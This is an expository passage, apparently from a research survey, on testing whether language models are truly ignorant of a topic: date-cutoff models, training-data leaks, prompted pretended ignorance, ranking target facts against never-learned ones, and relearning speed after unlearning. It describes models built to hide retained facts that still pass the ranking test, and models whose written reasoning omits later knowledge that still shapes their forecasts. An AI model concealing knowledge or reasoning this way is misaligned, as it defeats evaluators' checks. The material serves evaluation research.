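Other researchers have moved the cutoff back by a century, which leaves many more later events to test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. The collection has 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library, and training covered it about two and a half times.

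They tested it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. For each event, they measured how hard a short description and the year were for the model to predict, in bits per byte. The average was 1.235 for events before the cutoff and 1.604 for events after it. For a 60-byte description, the difference is about 22 bits, which makes the later text several million times less probable. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the period, so descriptions of recent events are not harder to predict for a model trained on text about them.

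This is what one would expect from a model with no information about events after 1913. But higher surprise reflects unfamiliar vocabulary as well as missing facts. Descriptions of later events use words such as "television", which would raise the surprise of a model from 1913 even in an invented sentence. The rise also begins slightly before the cutoff, possibly because most of the text dates from the nineteenth century and books about an event often appear years after it.

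Surprise also depends on how long after the cutoff an event happened. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The model's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* rose after the cutoff, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Events in 1935 were presumably easier to predict from text written before 1931 than events in 1960.

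No single level of surprisal indicates ignorance of a topic. If a topic began in 2020, a model with a 2010 cutoff would probably show higher surprisal on text about it than one with a 2019 cutoff, although neither was trained on such text. Using the older model as the baseline would make the model being tested seem to have retained more than it has. The best baseline is the model with the latest cutoff before the topic began.

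Luo and Shinnick's team also asked several historical models what they knew about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict criterion, a correct answer had to give the right year and add something true that was not in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Correct, before cutoff | Correct, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
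| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on nineteenth-century London text, got nothing right about events either before or after its cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues note that a score near zero on later events can show that nothing leaked only if the model can recall earlier ones. The talkie result is much better evidence of ignorance, because talkie answered a third of the older questions correctly.

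### When a model's knowledge really ends

The 0.1% for TypewriterLM amounts to about one question in 1,168, which concerned the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. In other tests, the model showed knowledge of Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both of these to periodicals. Library records can date a long-running series by its first volume, so the date filter let through the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, including volumes from after the civil rights movement.

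Talkie has similar leaks. It can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its developers had filtered the collection for anachronisms. Levine and colleagues mention wrong dates and later additions to old books, such as a modern introduction or footnote. So a date cutoff still needs a filter. These leaks favour the candidate, as do documents that slip past a topic filter.

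Teaching a model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge, because most example conversations are recent. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a conversational version of ChronoGPT. They had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept only those it classified with the highest confidence as using no knowledge from after 1999. They then gave each checkpoint a list of three US presidents and asked for the next. No checkpoint named a future president correctly. That rules out a large leak, but a model with as few leaks as TypewriterLM would probably pass the same test.

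The results for presidents also show that models can acquire knowledge later than their cutoff dates suggest. The checkpoints for 2008 and 2009 still gave George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election, and the 2010 checkpoint was the first to give Barack Obama.

For models that were not built around a date, the stated cutoff may be a poor guide to what they know. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on successive versions of the same source to estimate each model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it shows knowledge of that source. Effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported date and from one source to another.

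Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo 2's open training text for 14-word passages from the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes. Among the documents with a suitable passage, they found 68% of those published up to 2021 and none of those from 2023. The latest one they found dates from 2 November 2022, although the developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. Someone who relied on the stated date would expect the training text to include the Federal Reserve's statements from 2023, and might mistake ordinary ignorance of them for successful unlearning.

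Asking the model for its cutoff is no more reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) placed the cutoff of Amazon's Nova Lite at February 2023, but the model's answer was October 2021. An evaluator who relied on that answer would treat events from 2022 as absent from its training data.

Scoring how familiar documents are to a model is an unreliable way to check its training cutoff. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried this with ChronoGPT, documents from before a checkpoint's cutoff usually scored as less familiar than later ones, because the Federal Reserve's language had changed over the decades. For OLMo 2, a standard familiarity score could not separate documents that were in the training text from those that were not when they came from the same year and were of the same type. Searching the training text is much more reliable, but few developers publish it.

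### Separating the topic from the date

Even when its training text is dated accurately, an old model differs from a modern one in much more than its ignorance of one topic. To measure this, Levine and colleagues trained a model on modern web pages with the same architecture and compute as talkie. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

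They suspect the rest comes from the subjects old books cover and from scanning errors. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

A model's score also depends on how familiar the test's prose style is. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for an everyday scene, and kept only timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. TypewriterLM scored 36.2% and GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019, scored 48.2%. On a smaller set of these questions, rewritten in the prose of the 1800s, the scores were 40.0% and 41.2%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to about one. If an evaluator used TypewriterLM as the reference for a modern topic, part of its low score would come from unfamiliar English.

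Recent cutoffs reduce these problems, but the models are still weak. In direct comparisons by He and colleagues, ChronoGPT's answers won at most 17% of the time against those of a Qwen model of similar size that trained on about 31 times as much text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of dated text, are substantially closer to unrestricted ones. Their smaller size would still make the ignorance level too low for a much larger candidate.

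The remedy is to take the candidate and the reference from a single family of models that have the same design and size but different training cutoffs. DatedGPT comes close, since all its models trained on the same number of tokens. Each model took about 2,000 processor-hours to train, and the whole series took about 24,000. ChronoGPT is less well matched because its later checkpoints were trained on more text in total.

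A ladder also shows how much scores change for reasons unrelated to the topic. Suppose four models from one family get these scores:

| Cutoff (end of year) | COVID-19 questions | Questions on older viruses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34% | 50% |
| 2019 | 35% | 51% |
| 2021 | 47% | 53% |
| 2022 | 49% | 54% |

Scores on older viruses rise by about a point a year, probably because later text is better or more plentiful. The COVID-19 scores rise at the same rate before the pandemic and then jump by 12 points in two years. At the slower rate, a model with a 2022 cutoff but no text on COVID-19 would score about 38%. A candidate made from the 2022 model that scores 40% has kept about 2 of the 11 points that text on COVID-19 added, or 18% of the knowledge. Using the 2019 model's unadjusted 35% as the baseline would double the estimate to 36%.

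The adjustment assumes that nothing else relevant changed when the pandemic began, but research on vaccines and the immune system also surged. Some of that research would help a model answer COVID-19 questions even though it doesn't mention the disease. None of it was in the 2019 model's training data, so a candidate that learned it legitimately might appear to have retained the topic.

To correct for that, a developer could train the 2019 model further on text from 2020 to 2022, with COVID-19 filtered out. This is the same procedure as branching from an early checkpoint, except that the starting model has never learned the topic. The filter would have to cover three years of text and be unusually strict, since so much writing from those years mentions the pandemic.

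### Pretended ignorance

Where no such family exists, researchers may try telling a modern model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. (The paper gives the number of questions as both 477 and 470.) About 200 had been resolved before the earliest model cutoff and about 275 after the latest. The instruction set the date at 1 January 2023, before any of the questions had an answer.

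They scored forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

The paper's main result is that a 52% gap remains. This is easy to misread as the share of knowledge that the models kept. It is the share of a difference between scores:

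remaining gap = (B_after − B_told) / (B_after − B_before).

Here B_after is the score on questions settled after the cutoffs, B_before is the score on earlier questions without the instruction, and B_told is the score on those earlier questions with it. If the three scores were 0.24, 0.11 and 0.17, the remaining gap would be 0.07 / 0.13, or 54%. On average, the instruction worsened the models' forecasts about half as much as real ignorance would have. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics.

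The questions used to test real ignorance came later than those used to test pretended ignorance, but they do not seem to have been much harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The models' scores also worsened sharply at their own cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is a few months earlier, scored 0.204.

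Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from after the date, but their forecasts still benefited from later information. The gap was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.086) than for the others (0.064), even though their written reasoning mentioned such information slightly less often.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that prompting a model to adopt an earlier cutoff works better when the question refers directly to the later knowledge. Three models gave the older answer to about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president, but to only 19.2% of questions about the consequences of later events. For instance, a model given a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

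Reasoning models did much better on those questions, with success rates between 48% and 72%, which seems to contradict Li and Wang's result. But the tasks differ. The Olympics question has a definite older answer that a model can work out from the four-year cycle. A forecast is a probability, and any knowledge of the outcome can shift it toward the correct answer without appearing in the reasoning.

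Working out the older answer can also require the knowledge the model is supposed to lack. A model can deliberately exclude the pandemic only if it has learned that it happened and when. A model whose training text ended in 2018 would give the same answer, 2020, because that was the plan, and only this model could serve as a reference for one that never learned about COVID-19.

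## Can facts that no model has seen serve as the comparison?

A developer can test the candidate without a second model by comparing its scores on two sets of facts. One set belongs to the target topic, and the other contains facts of the same kind that the candidate never trained on (never-learned facts). If the candidate has lost the topic, it should assign about the same probability to the facts in both sets.

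An early version of this idea comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training text, then ranked it against the same sentence with other numbers. The inserted number was the least surprising, at 14.6 bits against 18.6 for the runner-up. They stress that the alternatives have to be similar, because any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", whichever of the two it trained on.

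Finding comparable unseen material is harder for ordinary text than for random digits. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided BBC news articles into some to forget, some to keep and some that the model never trained on. They used AUC to measure how well a familiarity score separates the first group from the last. A model trained on neither group should score about 0.5, but they warn that the two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to training, which would move even a retrained model away from 0.5. They therefore report each unlearned model's AUC relative to that of a retrained model. This corrects the bias but requires the retraining that a developer would like to avoid.

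### A testbed with invented facts

Yang and Yeung designed a test that needs no retrained model, then trained reference models to check whether it worked. They ran the experiment on nine open models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each model. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a cell.

In each cell, they trained a pretrained model (the base model) for another 200 to 250 steps on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget later (the target facts) and four to keep. Each fact linked an invented subject to an invented object, the way "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" links real ones, and appeared in three phrasings. The resulting injected model had learned both sets. They trained the reference model on the same stream without the four target facts. Going back to the base model does not count as successful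 unlearning, because it would also remove the facts to keep.

The researchers then applied up to five unlearning methods to each injected model, with four settings per method, and got 820 candidates. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, a gentler variant, make the target facts less probable. KL reversion trains the model to imitate the base model on the target facts and the injected model on everything else. Task-vector negation finds how training on the target facts alone changes the weights, then subtracts that change. The fifth method, which suits only some architectures, learns which weights to switch off.

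None of these methods simply continues training on text without the topic, so the study is informative about the test but doesn't show how a candidate made by continued training would score.

### Ranking target facts against never-learned ones

For each candidate, the test has four steps:

1. Write the target facts in phrasings that no training used. Do the same for a set of never-learned facts, which the researchers invented in the same way but left out of every model's training.
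2. For each fact, calculate the change in NLL from the base model to the candidate: Δ = NLL(candidate) − NLL(base).
3. Rank all the changes from lowest to highest.
4. Reject the candidate if the target facts are so low in the ranking that chance would rarely put them there.

Suppose four of the facts have these scores, in nats:

| Fact | Base model | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fact A | 9.0 | 6.9 | −2.1 |
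| Target fact B | 7.5 | 5.2 | −2.3 |
| Never-learned fact C | 8.8 | 9.1 | +0.3 |
| Never-learned fact D | 6.4 | 6.2 | −0.2 |

Changes in NLL clearly separate the target facts from the never-learned ones, because training lowered NLL by more than two nats on the target facts and barely changed it on the others. The candidate's NLL alone could make it appear to have forgotten target fact A, which has a higher NLL than never-learned fact D because A was harder to begin with.

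The base model is a fair starting point because it learned neither set. If unlearning damages the candidate in general, the changes should rise for both sets, and the ranking stays much the same. Starting from the injected model would bias the test, because that model already predicts the target facts well. Even partial forgetting would produce a rise on those facts and little change on the never-learned ones, so a candidate that had kept half of what it learned could look thoroughly ignorant.

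### How many facts the test needs

If a candidate treats the two kinds of fact alike, every ordering of them is equally likely. Four target facts and four never-learned ones can fall into

C(8, 4) = 70

different patterns in the ranking, and only one puts all the target facts at the bottom. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014, however much the candidate remembers.

That would be enough to reject a single candidate at the usual 0.05 level. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 candidates in each cell, and with that many tests some would fail by luck. They used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value among K candidates to be at most 0.05/K. With m target facts and n never-learned ones, the test can reject a candidate only if

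C(m + n, m) ≥ K / 0.05.

For 20 candidates, the bound is 400 patterns, so 70 are too few. With four facts of each kind, the test rejected none of the 820 candidates, and someone unaware of the bound might have concluded that all of them had succeeded.

With 16 never-learned facts, there are C(20, 4) = 4,845 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.0002. The test then rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. For 238 of them, all four target facts ranked below all 16 never-learned ones.

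Adding never-learned facts takes little work because the developer only has to write and score them, whereas adding target facts would change the experiment by giving the models more to learn and forget. Eight never-learned facts would have been enough to meet the bound for 20 candidates, but meeting it only makes rejection possible. With just four target facts, the test can still miss a small amount of remaining knowledge.

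### What the test catches

A developer with a reference model would normally check whether the candidate gives similar probabilities to the target facts. Yang and Yeung did this with the phrasings used in training and found candidates that matched the reference well. On new phrasings, the same candidates scored on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), so they still had knowledge that the training phrasings did not bring out.

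This is probably because several of the methods train directly on particular phrasings. The test rejected 77% to 87% of the candidates made by KL reversion, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. The two methods that act directly on weights removed facts more evenly across phrasings, but did more damage to the facts meant to be kept. Continued training on filtered text uses no phrasing of the target facts, so it may produce less of this mismatch. A developer should still test with new phrasings, because whether a model recalls a fact can depend on how the question is worded.

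Yang and Yeung validated the test on models whose state they already knew, using a further set of held-out phrasings. The test rejected the injected model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference model in 44. On an earlier set of phrasings, it accepted the reference model in 43.

Few measures do so well under this kind of check. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on a set of TOFU's fictitious authors and 30 on similar data without them, then tested whether common measures could tell the two groups apart. ROUGE, which compares the words of a model's answer with those of the correct one, had an AUC of only 0.79, because an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

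Yang and Yeung's panel also included models built to hide the target facts. For one of these, they subtracted 10 from the output scores of the words that answer the target questions and left the rest of the injected model unchanged. This model passed the ranking test in 28 of 45 cells. When they added their other checks on the model's outputs, including one for scores that are too high, it still passed in 12 cells, even though all its knowledge was intact.

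Another model sent any input that named a target subject to the base model and everything else to the injected model. The test rejected it in 35 cells and passed it in the other ten. The rejections were slightly accidental. The base model handled the target facts, so their scores changed by exactly zero, while training had shifted the injected model's scores on the never-learned facts a little.

### Passing is not equivalence

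This one-sided test detects only target facts that are too easy, so a candidate passes even if those facts are extremely difficult for it. The base model, whose changes are all zero, also passes, even though it has none of the facts that the candidate should keep. A developer therefore needs to check retention separately.

A candidate can also pass because the evidence against it is too weak. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% had target scores demonstrably within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level. The median gap was 1.93 nats. Some of the remaining 72% may also be within 0.93 nats, since four facts are too few to show this in every case.

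*TOFU*'s own measure of forgetting has a similar weakness. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) test whether the unlearned model and a retrained one differ in how probable they make true answers relative to false ones, and treat a high p-value as a sign of good forgetting. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. They acknowledge that a model producing gibberish can pass, because it gives true and false answers similarly low probabilities, and they rely on a separate measure of general ability to detect such models.

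### How much retrained models differ from each other

The 0.93 nats is an estimate of retraining noise, the difference between models retrained in the same way. Yang and Yeung trained three independent references in one cell from each family and compared their scores fact by fact. The 90th-percentile difference ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 in the noisiest, Qwen, with a median of 0.93. This variation is separate from the training-order effect that Yu and colleagues studied, because the stream of text stayed the same.

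In the Qwen models, a candidate could therefore score 2.8 nats below one reference on a single fact and still be within the normal range. Averaging over many facts would reduce the noise, provided it is mostly independent from one fact to the next. The tolerances are also uncertain, because three references per family are very few for estimating a 90th percentile.

Fixed thresholds ignore this noise, and they can also be too strict to meet. The researchers first required an NLL of at most 0.5 on the facts to keep. They also required that, after relearning the target facts, the candidate differ from the injected model by at most 0.5 on other text. The reference model passed all the checks in only 1 of 45 cells. Even the injected model, which had trained on the facts to keep, met the NLL limit in only four cells, because its median NLL on those facts was 1.20. We therefore learn little about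 the candidates from the fact that almost none passed.

They then set each family's tolerance from its retraining noise, and 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the cells. Twenty-nine of these were Qwen models, which had the widest tolerance. When the researchers applied the strictest family's tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four candidates passed. Noisy retraining makes success easier to claim, but only because the evaluator can't tell a good candidate from a mediocre one. Running the reference model through every check, as Yang and Yeung did, is a good way to find such problems before judging any candidates.

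### Why the comparison fails on TOFU

When the researchers switched from their own facts to TOFU, the test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. The model was Phi-1.5, and the reference was a version fine-tuned without 20 of the 200 authors. Its NLL was between 0.5 and 2 on answers about those 20 authors, while the NLL on new questions and answers that no model had trained on was near 8. A candidate that matched the reference perfectly would presumably have failed too.

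Yang and Yeung attribute the gap to inferable facts, particularly to TOFU's style. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers for each author from a list of attributes, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations. Each question contains the author's full name, and the answer usually repeats much of the question. When asked what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, a model should answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that uses the same sentence but guesses romance gets eight of the ten words right.

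Before any training on TOFU, Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the version of ROUGE that Maini and colleagues use, which measures how much of the correct answer a model reproduces in order. Fine-tuning on the other 180 authors then teaches a model how such answers are usually phrased. Some of the content is guessable too, because GPT-4 chose each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth.

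If style is the main cause, a better set of never-learned facts might solve the problem. A developer could have GPT-4 invent another 20 authors from the same instructions and keep them out of all training. The reference model would probably predict their facts roughly as well as those of the target authors. Yang and Yeung describe their new questions as matched, but a gap of six nats or more suggests their style differed from that of TOFU's questions. Carlini and colleagues' warning about dissimilar phrases applies here.

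### When the ignorance level can't be recovered

Better matching doesn't help if the remaining text implies the target facts. Suppose the target fact is that a certain virus has an RNA genome, and the remaining text says that every virus in its family does. A model that never learned the fact could infer it, but could not infer the genome type of an invented virus that no text mentions. Using the invented virus as the comparison would therefore make the NLL baseline for ignorance too high, and the candidate would appear to remember a fact that it had inferred.

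Yang and Yeung state this limit as a theorem about choosing among candidates without a retrained model. The evaluator knows three things: each candidate's NLL on the target facts, the injected model's NLLs on never-learned facts, and each candidate's distance from the injected model on other text after relearning the target facts. A candidate is adequate if it is close to the retrained model overall and its NLL on the target facts is at least as high as that model's. According to the theorem, a rule that always picks an adequate candidate exists if and only if the ignorance level can be calculated from these three things.

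One half of the proof uses two situations that the evaluator cannot tell apart. In the first, the remaining text implies the target facts, and the ignorance level is 2 nats. In the second, nothing implies them, and the level is 8 nats. Any fixed rule picks the same candidate in both situations. Since no candidate is assumed to be adequate in both, the rule must be wrong in at least one.

For the other half, the evaluator calculates the ignorance level, discards every candidate below it and selects the remaining candidate with the smallest difference after relearning. This works only if at least one candidate reaches the level and the selected one is close to the retrained model.

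Both assumptions are strong, as the researchers acknowledge. A candidate at 8 nats is also above a level of 2, so the first assumption excludes it only through the requirement of overall closeness. The second assumes much of what an evaluator wants to find out. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of NLLs on never-learned facts is known exactly, but a real evaluator has a sample of perhaps 16.

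Using never-learned facts requires a third assumption, that some known formula, such as an average, turns the injected model's scores on them into the ignorance level. The preprint's formal version also requires the same formula to give the same result for the target facts. With a simple average, the injected model would have to predict facts it has learned no better, on average, than facts it has never seen. The proof doesn't use this second requirement, so it may be a mistake.

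The theorem does not provide a way to tell whether a set of facts is inferable. To test this, Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and compare its NLL on the target facts with the injected model's. If the base model scores 7.5 nats with the evidence and the injected model scores 1, the evidence does little to help predict the facts, and most of the injected model's knowledge must come from training on them. If the base model instead scores 1.5, the facts are largely inferable.

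They tried this on invented facts that the remaining text supported to five different degrees. The estimated gaps fell in almost the same order as the true gaps (rank correlation 0.97), but they were off by 1.7 nats on average. An evaluator can therefore use the method to tell when never-learned facts are a poor baseline, but it is too imprecise for correcting the ignorance level. The evaluator also needs to know which passages support each fact.

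### Using the test on a real topic

For virology, the first difficulty is finding a base model that has learned neither set of facts, which Yang and Yeung's test requires. They had one because they added the target facts after pretraining. A large released model learned its virology during pretraining, so no copy saved late in pretraining is ignorant of the subject. A model pretrained on data with virology filtered out could be used instead, but a developer who had one of the right size could compare the candidate with it directly. A small filtered model might be enough to correct for how difficult each fact is, though nobody seems to have tested this.

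Choosing the never-learned facts is also difficult. Invented statements about real viruses are mostly false, and a model that knows general biology may assign them lower probability than true ones even if it never read any virology. Findings published after the candidate's training data ends would be true and unseen, but they may concern newer viruses or use newer terms, which would lower the probability the model assigns them for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

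The test fits better when a developer adds private records or manuals to a finished model and later wants to remove them. The model before the addition can serve as the base, and similar records that the developer never used can supply the never-learned facts. Even then, the only evidence for the ranking test comes from a July 2026 preprint that used small models and four target facts at a time.

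## How fast should an ignorant model learn the topic?

All the comparisons so far use a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to a text. Two models can agree on both and still learn the topic at very different speeds. If the topic has been removed, the model must also learn it at the same speed as a model that never knew it.

Lee and colleagues deliberately created such a pair in their Korean experiment. They call the English-only model an "oracle" and use "oracle matching" to mean training another model to reproduce its outputs.

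At each position in the text, this training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's probabilities for the next token (p) and the bilingual model's own (q):

D = Σ p ln(p / q), summed over all possible tokens.

If the oracle gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the imitator gives them 48%, 31% and 21%, D is about 0.0008 nats. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence fell close to zero for both the bilingual model and a freshly initialised network given the same training.

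For the relearning test, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and measured the loss on held-out Korean every five steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates. The former bilingual model learned Korean faster than the other two at every rate.

A network with only two weights shows how identical outputs can hide such a difference. Suppose it turns an input x into the output v × w × x, where w detects a pattern and v passes the result on. If v is zero, the output is zero whatever w is. Starting from v = 0, one training step on an example with input 1 and correct output 1, using a squared-error loss of ½(1 − output)² and a learning rate of 0.1, raises v by 0.1 × w. A network that kept w = 1 from earlier training then outputs 0.1, while one with w = 0.01 outputs 0.00001. Oracle matching may have worked similarly, changing what reached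 the output while leaving much of the processing of Korean in place.

### Did extra training cause the head start?

The three models had not trained on the same amount of text. The imitator was pretrained on two billion tokens, then trained on the same text again while it learned to imitate. The oracle was trained on one billion tokens in total. A model with more training may learn a language faster whether or not it knew that language before.

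The fresh network is a partial control. It trained on about twice as much text as the oracle and still learned Korean at nearly the oracle's pace, but it did not train for as long as the imitator. A better control would have been to give the oracle the same amount of further training.

The arithmetic version of the experiment is better matched. Lee and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on English text mixed with equations and short word problems covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For the oracle, they replaced the multiplication and division with more English. Both models trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens. The mixing ratios imply that addition and subtraction made up about an eighth of the text in both cases, so the models differed little except in the target topic.

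After oracle matching, the researchers trained the models on multiplication and division for 500 steps, or about two million tokens. The imitator again learned much faster than the oracle and the fresh network. It had still trained for twice as many steps as each of the other two, but those two had trained for the same number of steps. The difference in total tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result in either experiment.

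A further experiment links the head start more directly to the old weights. The researchers took models that had unlearned Korean or multiplication and division, shrank their weights by a fraction α and added random noise. Then they trained each damaged model to imitate its own earlier outputs. They scored the result as

(P − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the target topic after relearning. The score is 0 if the model relearns like the undamaged unlearned one and 1 if it relearns like a filtered model. Higher values of α gave higher scores. For Korean, even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. This suggests that relearning speed can detect partial forgetting as well as the two extremes.

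### The relearning ratio

Let T be the number of tokens of topic text that a model needs before its loss on held-out topic text falls to that of the unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi divide this number by the one for a filtered model of the same size:

relearning ratio = T(candidate) / T(filtered model).

If the filtered model needs a million tokens to reach the unfiltered model's level and the candidate needs 300,000, the ratio is 0.3. As with the Anamnesis Index, a value near 1 is consistent with removal, and a value well below 1 is consistent with suppression.

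The ratio combines how far a model has to go with how fast it gets there. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss is 3.0 nats per token:

| Model | Starting loss | Tokens to reach 3.3 | Further tokens to reach 3.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 3.30 | 0 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Candidate A | 6.00 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 1.0 |
| Candidate B | 3.15 | 0 | 50,000 | 0.5 |

Candidate A would pass as ignorant. But it took 40,000 tokens to bring an unusually high loss down to the filtered model's starting point, and from there it learned in 60% of the time the filtered model needed. Candidate B would fail, although it may be learning at the normal speed. If the filtered model also takes 50,000 tokens to get from 3.15 to 3.0, then B's only advantage is a lower starting loss, which the evaluator could have seen without any relearning.

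Real models can start with a very high loss and reduce it almost at once. Two of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 nats per token to 12.4 and 35.1, but both models relearned Korean quickly. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so the second model was far worse at Korean than a model with no information.

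Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, provides an even clearer case. It pretrains a model on text without medicine, with one step of gradient ascent on medical documents every 50 steps. They call this suppression during pretraining, although the model never gets to learn the topic normally. They compared two versions at 113 million parameters that differed only in whether the two kinds of step shared the optimizer's running averages. On medical research articles from PubMed, one version's loss started 0.47 nats above the unfiltered model's and the other's started 10.99 nats above it, but their relearning ratios were similar, at 1.66 and 1.62.

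An evaluator should therefore report the starting loss separately and start counting tokens at a loss that both models pass through. It would help to correct each model's output scores first, as Shilov and colleagues did.

### What counts as having learned the topic?

The level the models have to reach matters just as much. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model started with a loss only 0.23 nats above the unfiltered model's on PubMed articles, and it closed this gap after 120,000 tokens. But it had still not caught up in medicine even though it matched the unfiltered model on those articles. The gap in loss on the correct answers to medical questions grew from 1.37 nats before the relearning test to 1.54 nats afterwards.

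The filtered model had probably adapted to the vocabulary and style of research articles without learning many of the facts the questions covered. A relearning ratio based on PubMed loss mostly compares how quickly models make that adjustment. A developer who wants to know whether facts about viruses are still in the model should measure how quickly it reaches a chosen score on questions about viruses.

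The low threshold also makes the ratio imprecise. Each training step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model, which needed about 100,000, reached the threshold in two or three steps. A candidate that finished one step sooner would have a ratio of about 0.6, and smaller differences would be hard to detect. That is enough to show that a model learns more slowly than the filtered one, which is what Glarou and Jaggi wanted to know. For a candidate that may retain hidden knowledge, the values that matter are below 1, so the evaluator would need smaller steps or a harder target.

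### Why each model needs its own learning rate

Using the same learning rate for every model sounds fair, but the best rate can differ between them. Unlearning may change the scale of a model's weights and activations, so that an update of a given size is too timid for one model and disruptive for another. Suppose two models need these numbers of tokens:

| | Lower rate | Higher rate | Best rate for each |
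|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 80,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Filtered model | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Relearning ratio | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

An evaluator who used only the lower learning rate would conclude that the candidate had kept a lot of the topic. At the higher rate, the same candidate would seem harder to teach than an ignorant model. When each model is trained at its own best rate, the difference between them is small.

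Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate at which each model learned fastest. They checked that the next lower and next higher rates were both worse, because if the best rate had been at the edge of the range they tried, a better one might have been outside it. Rathi and Radford also chose a rate for each model.

Learning speed also depends on the optimizer. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model needed 270,000 tokens when they used AdamW, a standard optimizer, for both pretraining and relearning, and 130,000 when they used Muon, a newer one. Token counts from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and an evaluator has to run the filtered model and the candidate under the same conditions.

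### Suppressed models against filtered ones

Rathi and Radford provide the most direct comparison between a model that learned a topic and then unlearned it, and models that hardly saw it. They used RMU to suppress medical knowledge, then trained the RMU model and several filtered models on PubMed articles until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed fewer tokens than any filtered model, even though it started with a substantially higher loss. Its loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell more gradually.

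How suppressed it looks depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference model | Tokens it needed, relative to the RMU model | Relearning ratio of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many | 0.67 |
| Token filtering, loss masked | 3 times as many | 0.33 |
| Token filtering, placeholders | 13 times as many | 0.08 |

The same candidate gets a ratio of 0.67 with one reference model, which might pass for nearly complete removal, and 0.08 with the other, which would be a clear failure. The document filter let some medicine through, so its model had already learned some of the topic, while the model trained with placeholders probably had more left to learn. The evaluator should therefore state which filter the reference model used and report that model's starting loss.

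The gap between RMU and filtering widened with model size. Larger models needed fewer tokens to catch up, relative to their pretraining computation, and this number fell faster for RMU than for filtering. A ratio measured on small models would therefore make a large candidate seem more ignorant than it is.

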